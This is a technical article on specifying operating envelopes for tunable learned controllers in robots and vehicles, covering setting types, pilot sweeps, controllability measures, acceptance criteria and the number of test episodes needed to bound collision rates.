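# Specifying operating envelopes for learned controllers from tested performance

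## Tunable controllers and what an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is the set of settings at which an operator may run an adjustable controller. It matters for robots, vehicles and other machines whose learned control software can still be adjusted after training. For example, a delivery robot may stay far from obstacles and arrive late at one end of its range of settings, but move faster and collide more often at the other. Whoever decides which settings to allow usually relies on test runs at several of them, which measure how well the machine did its task and how often it collided.

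Most such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. The program runs in episodes, each of which ends with an arrival, a crash or a time limit. At each step it receives a reward, a number that is positive for progress and negative for a collision. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

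In ordinary training, the designer fixes the reward beforehand, so the trained policy has one built-in compromise between speed and caution, and changing it requires retraining. A tunable controller has a setting θ, a number or short list of numbers, that the operator can change without retraining the network.

### How one network comes to have many behaviours

At the start of each episode, the training program draws a setting at random from a range called the training range and holds it constant until the episode ends. It uses the setting to compute the reward and also feeds it into the network along with the sensor readings. Over millions of episodes, the network trains on much the same traffic under both heavy and light collision penalties. Because its input includes the setting, the network can learn a different response to each penalty.

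Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this on a very large scale at Apple, in a driving simulator called Gigaflow. They used self-play, in which one network controlled all the moving traffic, up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians per scene, for a total of 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Each agent's reward combined incentives to reach a goal, avoid collisions and keep to the lane with penalties for running red lights and accelerating harshly. The simulator drew the reward weights separately for each agent, and each agent observed only its own. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run lights, and a few would drive against the traffic, so every agent had to cope with neighbours whose weights it could not see. After training, a user could change the driving style by changing the weights, without further training.

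Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, adopt the scheme and write the reward of agent $i$ as

$$R_i = \sum_j c_i^j R^j,$$

where the $R^j$ are terms such as collision, leaving the road and comfort, and the coefficients $c_i^j$ are the setting. The machinery is cheap. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give their driving network ten such numbers, each rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and this raises its size from 614,000 parameters to 635,000.

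Tunability may still reduce performance, since one network now has to do the work of many. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports a goal score of 94.70% for a driver with Gigaflow-style weights as inputs, against 99.29% for the same baseline without them. The original Gigaflow policy beat specialist drivers on three benchmarks even with its conditioning, so the loss is not inevitable. Still, a developer who needs only one driving style has some reason to leave out those inputs.

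### Kinds of setting

Operators can infer more from the values of some settings than others. They can infer very little from a reward weight, because its meaning depends entirely on the controller that was trained with it. In the driving policy of Distelzweig and colleagues, the penalty for a collision is $w + 0.1v$, where $w$ is the collision weight, drawn between 0 and 3, and $v$ is the speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a penalty of $w(1 + 0.1v)$ and draws $w$ between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a weight of zero therefore means a penalty of 1 in the first system and no penalty in the second. In the second system, a collision with another vehicle also ends the agent's run if $w$ is at least 0.5; otherwise the agent drives on.

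Named presets hide even more. Distelzweig and colleagues define an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver. The aggressive one has a collision weight of 0.2, but the normal and the cautious ones both have 3.0 and differ in other entries, among them a target speed of 20 against 5. (The cautious driver in fact collided slightly more often than the normal one, so a label needs checking before anyone relies on it.)

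A cost limit is easier to interpret. The designer takes collisions or other harms out of the reward and counts them separately as cost, and the setting is the largest total cost the policy should incur in an episode. If the only cost is 1 for a collision, and a collision ends the episode, the expected cost is the collision rate, so the operator can compare the limit directly with test results. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a single policy that adapts to cost limits not used in training. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy from recorded data, and in its experiments the actual cost rose with the target cost and stayed below it. That result applies to the tasks tested, and setting a limit does not guarantee that a policy will stay within it, so the policy's actual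 cost still has to be measured.

A risk level works on the spread of outcomes. The same action in the same situation can turn out well or badly, so its return has a probability distribution, and a policy can learn this distribution in place of the average alone. The commonest way to use it is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR: the average return over the worst fraction β of outcomes. If $Z_u$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of outcomes fall below, then

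$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^\beta Z_u \, du .$$

At β = 1 the controller maximises its average return over all outcomes, and at smaller values it maximises the average over only the worst fraction β. Suppose a narrow passage returns 100 nine times in ten and −100, for a crash, once in ten, while a detour always returns 70. The passage averages 80, so a controller at β = 1 takes it. At β = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes in the passage is half crashes and half successes, which average 0, so the controller takes the detour. For any β above 0.1 the passage is worth 100 − 20/β, so a small change in β around 2/3 is enough to switch the controller from one route to the other. Setting β to 0.2 determines which outcomes the controller considers but not how many of them are crashes, so β can't be read as a collision probability.

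Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, used the method described above to make β an input to a robot's navigation policy, with a new value for each training episode. Operators can then keep β fixed during a run or let software lower it when, for instance, an obstacle comes close. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object to changing β during a run because a policy trained with one value per episode has little experience of such changes. For a similar reason, a controller whose β will change during use needs tests in which β changes, since runs at constant β are evidence only about operation at constant β.

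An operator can tune some controllers by setting a target return. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer as learning to predict the next action from the trajectory so far and the return still to come. The operator supplies the desired return, and the network produces the actions that went with such returns in its training data. *CounterPlay* (2026), a paper on repairing self-play drivers, groups this method with Gigaflow's reward weights as ways to get a family of behaviours from one network. The method is unreliable when high returns in the data came from luck, because asking for a high return does not make the luck recur. An operator can also ask for a combination of high return and low cost that no policy could achieve.

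The last kind of setting needs no special training. The operator combines a fast policy and a cautious one by setting the share λ of the fast one. If a random draw picks one policy for each whole episode, the collision rate is exactly $\lambda c_1 + (1-\lambda)c_0$, where $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the rates of the fast and cautious policies, and the expected return mixes in the same proportion. Averaging the two policies' actions at every step has no such formula, and the resulting controller can be worse than either policy. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average drives into it. A third way is to average the parameters of the networks. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe this for large models, where developers train one copy for each objective and interpolate between the copies at run time.

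### The envelope as a set of settings

Whatever kind of dial the controller has, the definition of the envelope is the same. Let $c(\theta)$ be the collision rate at setting θ, meaning the probability of a collision in an episode, and let $R(\theta)$ be the expected return. The operating envelope is

$$E = \{\theta : c(\theta) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ R(\theta) \ge r\},$$

under stated operating conditions, that is, a stated environment of traffic, weather and tasks. The ceiling α and the floor r are acceptance criteria, numerical limits that somebody has to choose. Both are necessary. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies any ceiling on collisions.

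The second condition can mislead when the setting consists of reward weights, because each setting then defines its own reward. A policy with a light collision penalty can get a higher return merely because its reward penalizes crashes less. For $R(\theta)$ to be comparable across settings, the tester must score every run with one fixed reward.

An operating envelope describes a controller's settings, while the older aviation term "flight envelope" describes an aircraft's states. According to *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a flight envelope is the set of states in which the aircraft stays within its structural, aerodynamic, propulsion and control limits, and engineers establish it mainly by flight testing. A state such as speed or altitude changes from second to second, and the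 pilot or autopilot has to keep it inside the envelope. A setting stays where the operator put it while the machine passes through thousands of states. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is a third concept, the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and hours of the day, for which the designers built the system. An operating envelope assumes such conditions, because a setting that passes on dry roads may fail on wet ones.

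Control engineers have long adjusted controllers to circumstances, a practice they call gain scheduling. A gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. An aircraft's control surfaces have more effect at high speed, so an autopilot with one fixed gain would be too sluggish at low speed or too violent at high speed. Engineers work out suitable gains for several speeds and altitudes, and the autopilot interpolates between them in flight. They usually have equations for the aircraft around each of those points and can analyse its stability there. For a large neural network, nobody has a comparable formula for calculating the collision rate from θ, so the envelope has to be based on tests.

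### What a measured trade-off looks like

A trade-off curve shows how return and collision rate change as the setting varies. *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example with two points. On the driving benchmark NAVSIM, its planner with conservative weights scored 99.1 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 87.2 for progress along the route; with aggressive weights it scored 98.7 and 93.3. The collision score fell by only 0.4 points, but its shortfall from a perfect score grew by more than two fifths, from 0.9 to 1.3. The benchmark's overall score rose from 93.5 to 94.9, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would choose the setting with more collisions.

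These numbers, which come from an appendix, deserve some caution. The paper's main results, with identical overall scores, give both styles 98.9 for avoiding collisions and 90.5 and 93.9 for progress, so they show no loss of safety with the extra progress. Jiao and colleagues also place the weights in the training loss, so this is not a comparison of one trained network under two settings.

Choi and colleagues show this. They ran one trained network for 500 episodes at each of four risk levels, in 50 simulated environments that were new to it. They did this for a robot with sparse range readings all around it and for one with a narrow forward view.

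| Risk level β | Collisions per episode, sparse | Return, sparse | Collisions per episode, narrow | Return, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 487.8 | 0.67 | 403.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 512.0 | 0.59 | 451.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 507.6 | 0.81 | 452.0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 505.2 | 1.15 | 458.8 |

The collision figures are average counts, which can exceed 1, but the definition works for them too. Suppose the ceiling is 0.3 collisions per episode and the floor on return is 500. With sparse readings, only β = 0.5 passes, because the more cautious level has too low a return and the less cautious ones have too many collisions. With the narrow view, no level passes and the envelope is empty. The collision ceiling is needed because collisions barely affect the return. Each one subtracts 10 points of reward, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.55 collisions lowers a return of about 500 by less than 4 points. β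 = 0.5 passes only narrowly, with 0.29 collisions per episode, and a repeat of the 500 episodes could easily put that figure above 0.3.

To get from such a table to an envelope, an engineer first checks that the setting works as labeled, then fixes the acceptance criteria and plans the tests. The engineer uses the results to determine which tested settings pass, then considers the untested settings, first those between the tested points and then those beyond them. Finally, the engineer adds a safety margin and makes sure that the envelope stays valid once the machine is in use.

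## Checking that the setting does what its label says

Before any formal test, an engineer runs the controller at a few values across the setting's whole range and plots each measure against the setting. This pilot sweep is meant to show whether the setting changes the controller's behaviour at all, and whether the change goes in the direction the label indicates. A tester who skips it may run thousands of episodes that measure the same behaviour under several labels. The sweep is far too small to show that any value of the setting is safe.

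In this invented example, a delivery robot has one setting θ between 0 and 1, labelled "pace", and the engineer runs 200 simulated deliveries at each of six values of θ.

| Pace θ | Collisions in 200 deliveries | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 82 |
| 1 | 22 | 79 |

The return climbs steadily up to θ = 0.8, so the setting does affect the controller's behavior. Collisions look flat up to 0.6, but the counts are too small to distinguish a flat response from a slow rise. The single collision at θ = 0 is also no evidence that the slowest pace is more dangerous than the next one. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the collision count triples, so the formal tests will need extra values of θ in that range. At θ = 1 collisions more than double again without a rise in return to make up for it, so the engineer can drop that value.

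Since collisions are rare, it helps to record a measurement that every episode yields, such as the robot's closest approach to an obstacle. Two hundred distances per setting can show how the settings rank when two or three collisions are too few to do so. Equal steps between tested values suit a setting like pace, but a penalty weight usually needs steps of a constant factor, because nobody knows its useful range beforehand.

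Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, swept such a weight from 0.001 to 1,000. A robot arm had to move a rod between six fixed obstacles, through gaps that the operator had chosen, and the weight set how strongly the controller avoided contact. With no weight on avoidance, the arm succeeded in 35% of episodes. Success reached 100% at a weight of 1 and stayed at 90% from 10 to 1,000. At these large weights, however, the arm went around the obstacles instead of through the chosen gaps. The success rates didn't show this, but a second plot, of how often the arm passed through the right gap, did. The best weight also depended on the size of each steering step. When Jia and How made the steps four times as large, success at a weight of 1 fell from 100% to 56%, and a weight of 0.1 did better. A sweep is therefore valid only for the values of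 the other parameters used in it.

Some researchers already require the sweep before further work. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a program that learns which preferences to give a tunable controller. Before evaluating the program, the paper tests the controller alone at eleven fixed weightings of achievement against energy use, over 200,000 episodes, and confirms that intermediate weightings give intermediate results.

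### Controllability and rank correlation

Controllability is the degree to which a change of setting produces the intended change in behaviour. The definition comes from de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, who propose measuring it separately for each objective with a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient, the one they use, depends only on order. The engineer ranks the $n$ settings from lowest to highest, ranks the measured results in the same way, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each setting. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

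$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

It is 1 if the result rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if there is no overall trend.

For the delivery robot, the settings have ranks 1 to 6 and the collision counts have ranks 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6. Only the first two ranks differ, by one place each, so the sum of squared differences is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The returns have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, which also gives 0.94. The coefficient is the same for both swaps, though the first depends on a single collision and the second occurs at the setting where the robot starts to crash often, so the coefficient can't replace the plot.

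A high coefficient from very few settings is weak evidence. Four results will fall in the same order as their settings by chance one time in 24, and six results one time in 720. *PROMO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, therefore reports the controllability it measures at four settings, for comparison with other methods, separately from the figure it gets from a sweep of 100 settings.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried the measure on three games: Tetris, a Snake game with many snakes on one board, and a simplified battle-arena game (MOBA) between two teams of five. Each game had three objectives, and the setting was a list of three weights that sum to one. They compared a conditioned agent, which receives the weights as input, with two agents that do not receive them. One was trained with the standard algorithm PPO on a single fixed reward, and the other had the same multi-objective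 training as the conditioned agent. For each algorithm and game, they trained 30 agents from different random seeds and selected the best runs. They evaluated the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weightings.

| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, no weights as input | Hypervolume, conditioned | Rank correlations, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
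| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |

In Tetris, all three weights work as intended. In Snake, the weight on deaths, which penalizes hitting walls or other snakes, controls its objective almost perfectly, but raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains makes the agent eat less of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward design causes this reversal. One possible mechanism, which they do not test, is that a high weight on eating remains leaves little weight for staying alive, because the weights sum to one, so the snake may die before it eats much.

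*PROMO* averages its coefficients over the objectives. In Snake, one of the controller's weights works very well and another works backwards, but the average would be 0.05, as if the controller hardly responded. Separate coefficients are more useful for an operating envelope, since an operator could safely be given the first weight but not the second.

These numbers describe only the best runs, and there are no figures for how much the correlations vary among the 30 seeds. An engineer can't assume that a second network from the same training program will respond as the first did, so the sweep has to use the exact network that will go into service.

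### Why hypervolume does not detect the fault

Researchers usually score tunable controllers differently. *PCHC* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, names hypervolume and sparsity as the two common measures. To calculate hypervolume, a tester plots each setting's result as a point, with one axis per objective and higher values being better. The tester then picks a poor reference point and measures the region between it and the results, which contains every point that at least one result equals or beats on every axis. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area.

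Suppose a tunable controller scores (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9) at its three settings. Its hypervolume, the total area covered by the rectangles between these points and the reference point (0, 0), is 48. A second controller that scores (8, 8) at every setting has a hypervolume of 64, so it ranks higher even though its setting has no effect. If the first controller's dial were wired backwards, so that the setting for speed gave the most caution, its hypervolume would still be 48, because hypervolume depends on the results a controller can reach, regardless of which setting produces each one.

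PPO had the largest hypervolume in two of the games, MOBA and Snake, although it takes no setting. The conditioned agent came first only in Tetris. Expected utility was no better at showing whether the setting works, because it takes the best available result for each weighting, whichever setting produced it. PPO again led in MOBA and Snake. Sparsity, the average gap between neighbouring results, did separate the conditioned agent from the others, but in the wrong direction, because a smaller gap is conventionally better and the agents that always do the same thing have the smallest gaps. These results don't make hypervolume a bad measure of quality, because PPO did play MOBA much better, and a buyer who needs only one behaviour might well choose it.

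### When the order breaks in the middle

There is a reason to expect order from a penalty weight. Suppose a controller really maximises $R - wC$, where $R$ is return, $C$ is expected cost and $w$ is the weight. Let policy 1 be best at $w_1$ and policy 2 at a larger weight $w_2$. Then

$$R_1 - w_1C_1 \ge R_2 - w_1C_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 - w_2C_2 \ge R_1 - w_2C_1 .$$

Adding the two gives $(w_2 - w_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$, so $C_2$ cannot exceed $C_1$. A larger penalty therefore never raises the cost. If a sweep shows a rise, the cause may be sampling noise, a controller that is not maximising what it should, or a mismatch between the tester's measure and the cost the controller is minimising.

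*TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where at least two of these seem to apply. Its method must get a simulated robot past a circular barrier to a goal, using 39 already trained policies, none of which was trained for that goal. At every step, it scores each policy by its expected value for the goal minus a weight $c$ times its probability of hitting the barrier, and takes the best action. The useful values of $c$ lay between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 in this task, while $c$ was 5 in another task with a robot arm.

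One sweep covered three values of $c$, with three evaluation seeds of 300 episodes each. As $c$ went from 64,000 to 128,000 to 1,000,000, the robot hit the barrier in 36%, 29% and 9% of episodes, and reached the goal in 63%, 37% and 10%. The order was the same for all three seeds. A second sweep covered five values of $c$ and five barrier sizes, with a single run of 300 episodes for each combination. When $c$ rose from 128,000 to 256,000, the hit rate increased at four of the five sizes, including from 45% to 55% with the largest barrier. The first sweep did not test 256,000, which is partly why its hit rate fell at each step.

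Chehade and colleagues attribute the reversals to the limited number of episodes and to switching between policies of similar risk. Noise could easily account for the smaller reversals. The rise from 45% to 55% is about 2.5 times the standard error (the typical random error of such a difference), so chance is a less convincing explanation there, even allowing for its being the largest of several. Switching can produce a real reversal because the penalty uses the risk of following one policy for a whole episode, whereas the robot follows a mixture that changes from step to step. A larger $c$ can move it to policies that are each slightly safer alone but hit the barrier more often in combination. Such a controller does not exactly maximise $R - wC$, so the proof above does not cover it.

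### When no tested setting is good enough

The response to a setting can also be so poor that the envelope is empty. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) study a policy that its owner is not allowed to change, for instance because any change would need a new approval. They combine it at run time with a second policy trained for new goals such as speed or efficiency. The setting α is the weight on the original policy, so α = 1 restores that policy completely, and with α near 0 the combined controller mostly follows the new one.

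They tested five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 on 18 harder walking and running tasks, with 25 episodes per setting. Even at its best tested value, steering helped on three tasks, made no clear difference on seven and did harm on eight. Seven of those eight were among the nine tasks whose training data included expert runs. According to the abstract, all nine suffered at every setting, but the results for individual tasks show gains on two. If the acceptance criterion is a return no lower than the unsteered policy's, no tested setting qualifies on the eight harmed tasks, which leaves the operator with α = 1. The scores are the simulator's standard return, so a small loss under the "efficient" goal may only reflect lower energy use.

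That excuse doesn't cover the worst case. On one walking task with "speed" as the goal, the original policy had a return of 4,920, and at α = 0.9, supposedly nine tenths the original, the return was 78. The label misleads here because α isn't the original policy's share of the action. Each policy proposes an average action $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ around it, and the combined action is

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha\,\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_1/\sigma_1^2}{\alpha/\sigma_0^2 + (1-\alpha)/\sigma_1^2},$$

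with 0 for the original policy and 1 for the new one. If the new policy's spread is a third of the original's, then α = 0.9 gives terms of 0.9 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the robot acts on the midpoint between the two. How far this accounts for the collapse is unknown, but it shows that a setting "close to the original" can be far from it in behaviour.

In another walking task, the return fell from 467 at α = 0.1 to 123 at α = 0.9, while the unsteered policy reached 582. Someone who stopped the sweep at 0.9 would conclude that α should be as low as possible, but the best value was 1. A pilot should therefore include both ends of the range and the controller with the adjustment switched off.

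### One training method at thirteen intersections

A study of traffic signals shows how much the response to a setting can vary between controllers trained by the same method. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam and Schmidtner (2026) trained a separate controller for each of 13 simulated intersections. The setting, from 0 to 1, is the weight given to bus delays relative to delays to all traffic. They ran ten three-hour simulations of each controller at each of eleven settings.

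At one New York intersection, the controller's weight setting works as labelled. As the weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7, the average bus delay falls from 16.6 seconds to 14.0 and 11.3, and the delay to other vehicles grows from 10.1 to 10.9 and 12.3. At a Chicago intersection, the bus delays at the same weights are 36.4, 30.7 and 32.9 seconds. The last two differ by much less than the variation between simulations, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 may have no effect on bus delay or may increase it. The same change clearly delays other traffic. Its average delay rises from 58 to 65 seconds, and that of the worst-delayed tenth of vehicles rises from 174 to 198. The operator of this intersection therefore has no evident reason to set the weight above 0.5.

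At a second Chicago intersection, no setting beat a simple rule-based controller on both kinds of delay, even though Adam and Schmidtner had tuned their training method there. The hypervolume at that site was still 77% of the possible area. At a Los Angeles intersection it was only 52%, yet the learned controller beat the rule-based one on both delays at about nine of its eleven settings. Adam and Schmidtner used one reference point for all sites, so the percentage largely reflects how congested an intersection is. They recommend treating the weight as a "bounded knob", with high values for exceptional cases and a return to lower ones if delays to other traffic pass a threshold.

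### Relabel, restrict or retrain

If no measure changes over the whole range, the machine behaves the same at every setting, and the engineer can test it at one setting as an ordinary controller or send it back for training. Rank correlation detects this fault poorly because it ranks random differences as readily as real ones, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues left it blank for the agents without a setting. The spread of the results is a better guide. If the measures are flat over only part of the range, the engineer can keep one value from that part and use the test episodes elsewhere. A constant number of collisions is not enough to justify this if return or closest approach is still changing.

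If a setting works backwards across its whole range, for example because a programmer gave a penalty the wrong sign, it may need only a new label. The wrong label wouldn't invalidate the envelope, which depends on measured collision rates, but it would mislead an operator who turns the dial towards "cautious" in an emergency. In a mild example, the cautious preset of Distelzweig and colleagues collided slightly more often than the normal one. Relabelling is risky when nobody knows why the setting works backwards. If the Snake agent's corpse weight does so because of the other two weights, it may work as labelled when those take different values, and then retraining with a better reward is the sounder remedy.

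If the response reverses in the middle of the range, the easiest first step is to repeat the settings on either side of the reversal with fresh random seeds and more episodes. If the reversal persists, the engineer can end the range where the response stops following the order of the settings, as with the Chicago signal, or replace the continuous dial with a short list of tested values. A list also works when the response has a jump in it. Retraining takes the most work, since the new network needs a new sweep, but it is the only remedy that can help if the settings the operator most wants are the ones that don't work as labeled.

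A good rank correlation does not guarantee that any setting is acceptable. With the largest barrier in Chehade and colleagues' second sweep, the correlation between $c$ and the hit rate is −0.9, which is close to perfect order. But the lowest of the five hit rates is still 19%, at a setting where the robot reaches its goal in only 9% of episodes. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of a change, so collision rates that rise steadily from 1.00% to 1.01% over the range give the same value as rates that rise steadily from 1% to 50%. If a robot never collides at any setting, every setting meets the ceiling, even though there is no rank correlation between setting and collisions.

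## Writing the acceptance criteria and planning the tests

A usable acceptance criterion names an event to count, a unit of exposure such as a delivery or an hour, and a maximum rate for the event. It also sets a minimum return and the largest acceptable chance of approving a setting whose true event rate exceeds the maximum. "The robot should be safe enough" is not usable, because no test could show that the robot had failed it. The engineer should write these criteria down before the formal tests, because afterwards it is easy to find limits that the favourite setting happens to meet.

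### What to count, and per what

In the pilot sweep of the delivery robot, every contact counted as a collision, including a brush against a hedge. For the formal tests, the engineer adds a class of serious collisions, which covers any contact with a person and any contact at more than 1 metre per second. The ceilings are 2% of deliveries for all collisions and 0.1% for serious ones.

Aviation has long set stricter limits on how often more severe failures may occur. *AC 25.1309-1*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on aircraft systems, allows minor failures to be probable, but requires failures with "major" effects to average fewer than one in 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones fewer than one in a billion.

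The logging software also has to score runs correctly. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports that the simulator's built-in score had rejected 73 acceptable runs only because of collision flags raised while the scene was resetting.

The unit of exposure can change which setting looks safer. Suppose the robot has a serious collision in 0.1% of deliveries at both a slow and a fast pace, but a delivery takes 20 minutes at the slow pace and 10 at the fast one. The two paces look equally safe per delivery, but the fast one has twice as many collisions per hour. An operator with a fixed number of parcels should use the rate per delivery, since the expected number of collisions is the same at either pace. The hourly rate is better for a robot that patrols for a fixed shift.

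The engineer sets the floor by scoring every run with one fixed reward and requiring a mean return of at least 60. A real operator may need several such floors. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, lists target rates for improper stops, strandings and slow driving, and includes the collisions these may cause. An overly cautious controller can therefore fail on safety as well as usefulness.

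### Who sets the limits

In Europe, manufacturers of automated vehicles write most of their own acceptance criteria and test plans. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. A footnote suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. In the European Commission's guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this number is only an example. A manufacturer may set the limit per kilometre or per trip, or use another measure, if it can justify the comparison.

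UN News (2026) reported that the global rules the United Nations adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these systems, the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Waymo's twelve release criteria include collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark, but Favarò and colleagues publish no target values. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use and then on minimum values.

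ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, shows how to derive an acceptance limit from accident statistics. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the system may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. If human drivers travel $M$ kilometres in a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the system must not brake wrongly more than once per $M/A$ kilometres. A safety factor can make this limit stricter. There may be no comparable statistics for a pavement robot, in which case the operator has to choose a limit and justify it.

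### Why a single score is a poor criterion

If the acceptance criterion subtracts a penalty for each collision from the return and accepts the settings with the highest totals, enough extra return can offset any number of collisions. A ceiling on collisions prevents this. The ranking of settings also depends on the size of the penalty. In the pilot, the robot had a return of 78 and collisions in 1.5% of deliveries at θ = 0.6, against 82 and 4.5% at the faster setting, θ = 0.8. With a penalty of 100 per collision, the totals are 76.5 and 77.5, so the faster setting ranks higher. With a penalty of 200, they are 75 and 73, so the slower setting does.

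In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) used a weighted score to rank candidate collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Many of the candidates alerted in nearly every encounter, so they gave alerts a weight of 0.80 and near-collisions only 0.05. The top-ranked candidate had near-collisions in 0.61% of test encounters. Another, with 0.44%, ranked third because it alerted about twice as often. They also had reason to distrust that candidate because two more networks trained with the same rewards almost always alerted. All of the top five had at least four times the near-collision rate of the existing system that served as the target, so a limit set at that rate would have rejected them all. Cone and colleagues also kept changing the weights after seeing which networks ranked highest. That is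 reasonable when searching for a better design, but an acceptance test needs criteria that are fixed before the results are known.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a test procedure for robot arms, sets five separate limits, and a policy must meet all of them to pass. One is a grasp success rate of at least 92%. Another is zero collisions over the whole test, which becomes stricter as the number of trials increases. A policy that collides in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

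An average over operating conditions can also hide excessive risk in one of them. Suppose the robot makes 90% of its deliveries on dry pavements and 10% on wet ones, with serious collisions in 0.05% of the dry deliveries and 0.5% of the wet ones. The overall rate is 0.095%, just under the 0.1% ceiling, but the rate on wet pavements is five times the ceiling. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore separates "global" criteria, for overall performance, from criteria for individual scenarios. Waymo uses both kinds, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios in its collision-avoidance tests. The engineer decides that the delivery robot must meet both ceilings in each condition separately.

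### How many clean episodes

Let ε be the collision rate that the test should rule out, here the ceiling, and β the permitted chance of accepting a setting whose rate is higher. (This β has nothing to do with the risk level of a CVaR controller.) At a true rate of exactly ε, an episode has no collision with probability 1 − ε, and $N$ independent episodes are all clean with probability

$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

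At any higher rate the probability is lower. So if the engineer accepts a setting only after $N$ clean episodes, a setting above the ceiling gets through with a probability of at most β. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For a ceiling of 0.1% and β = 0.05, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 deliveries without a serious collision. At this β, the required number is approximately 3/ε. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the same formula to certify a base policy before training a faster one from it.

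The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a given number of failure-free trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts this bound at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The robot's 200 collision-free pilot deliveries at θ = 0.2 rule out only collision rates above 1.5%.

The 95% confidence level, 1 − β, describes the test procedure. It isn't the probability that a setting which passes is safe, because that also depends on how many of the tested settings are bad. *CORE-RL* (2026) distinguishes the ceiling, which expresses how much risk the operator tolerates, from the confidence level, which expresses how much uncertainty from limited testing the operator tolerates. ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level but uses 67% in its example. Raising the confidence level from 67% to 95% multiplies the required testing by 2.7.

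For rates per hour or kilometre, the corresponding amount of testing is $-\ln\beta$ divided by the ceiling. A ceiling of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour at 95% confidence requires 30 million hours without a death in a single setting, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving by one vehicle, so nobody can verify it directly before release.

### When a collision happens

A rule that allows no collisions fails many good settings. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the ceiling, 2,995 deliveries all stay clean only 22% of the time. The engineer can allow $k$ collisions in exchange for a longer test, and Cloete and colleagues give the formula for that case:

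$$\beta = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} .$$

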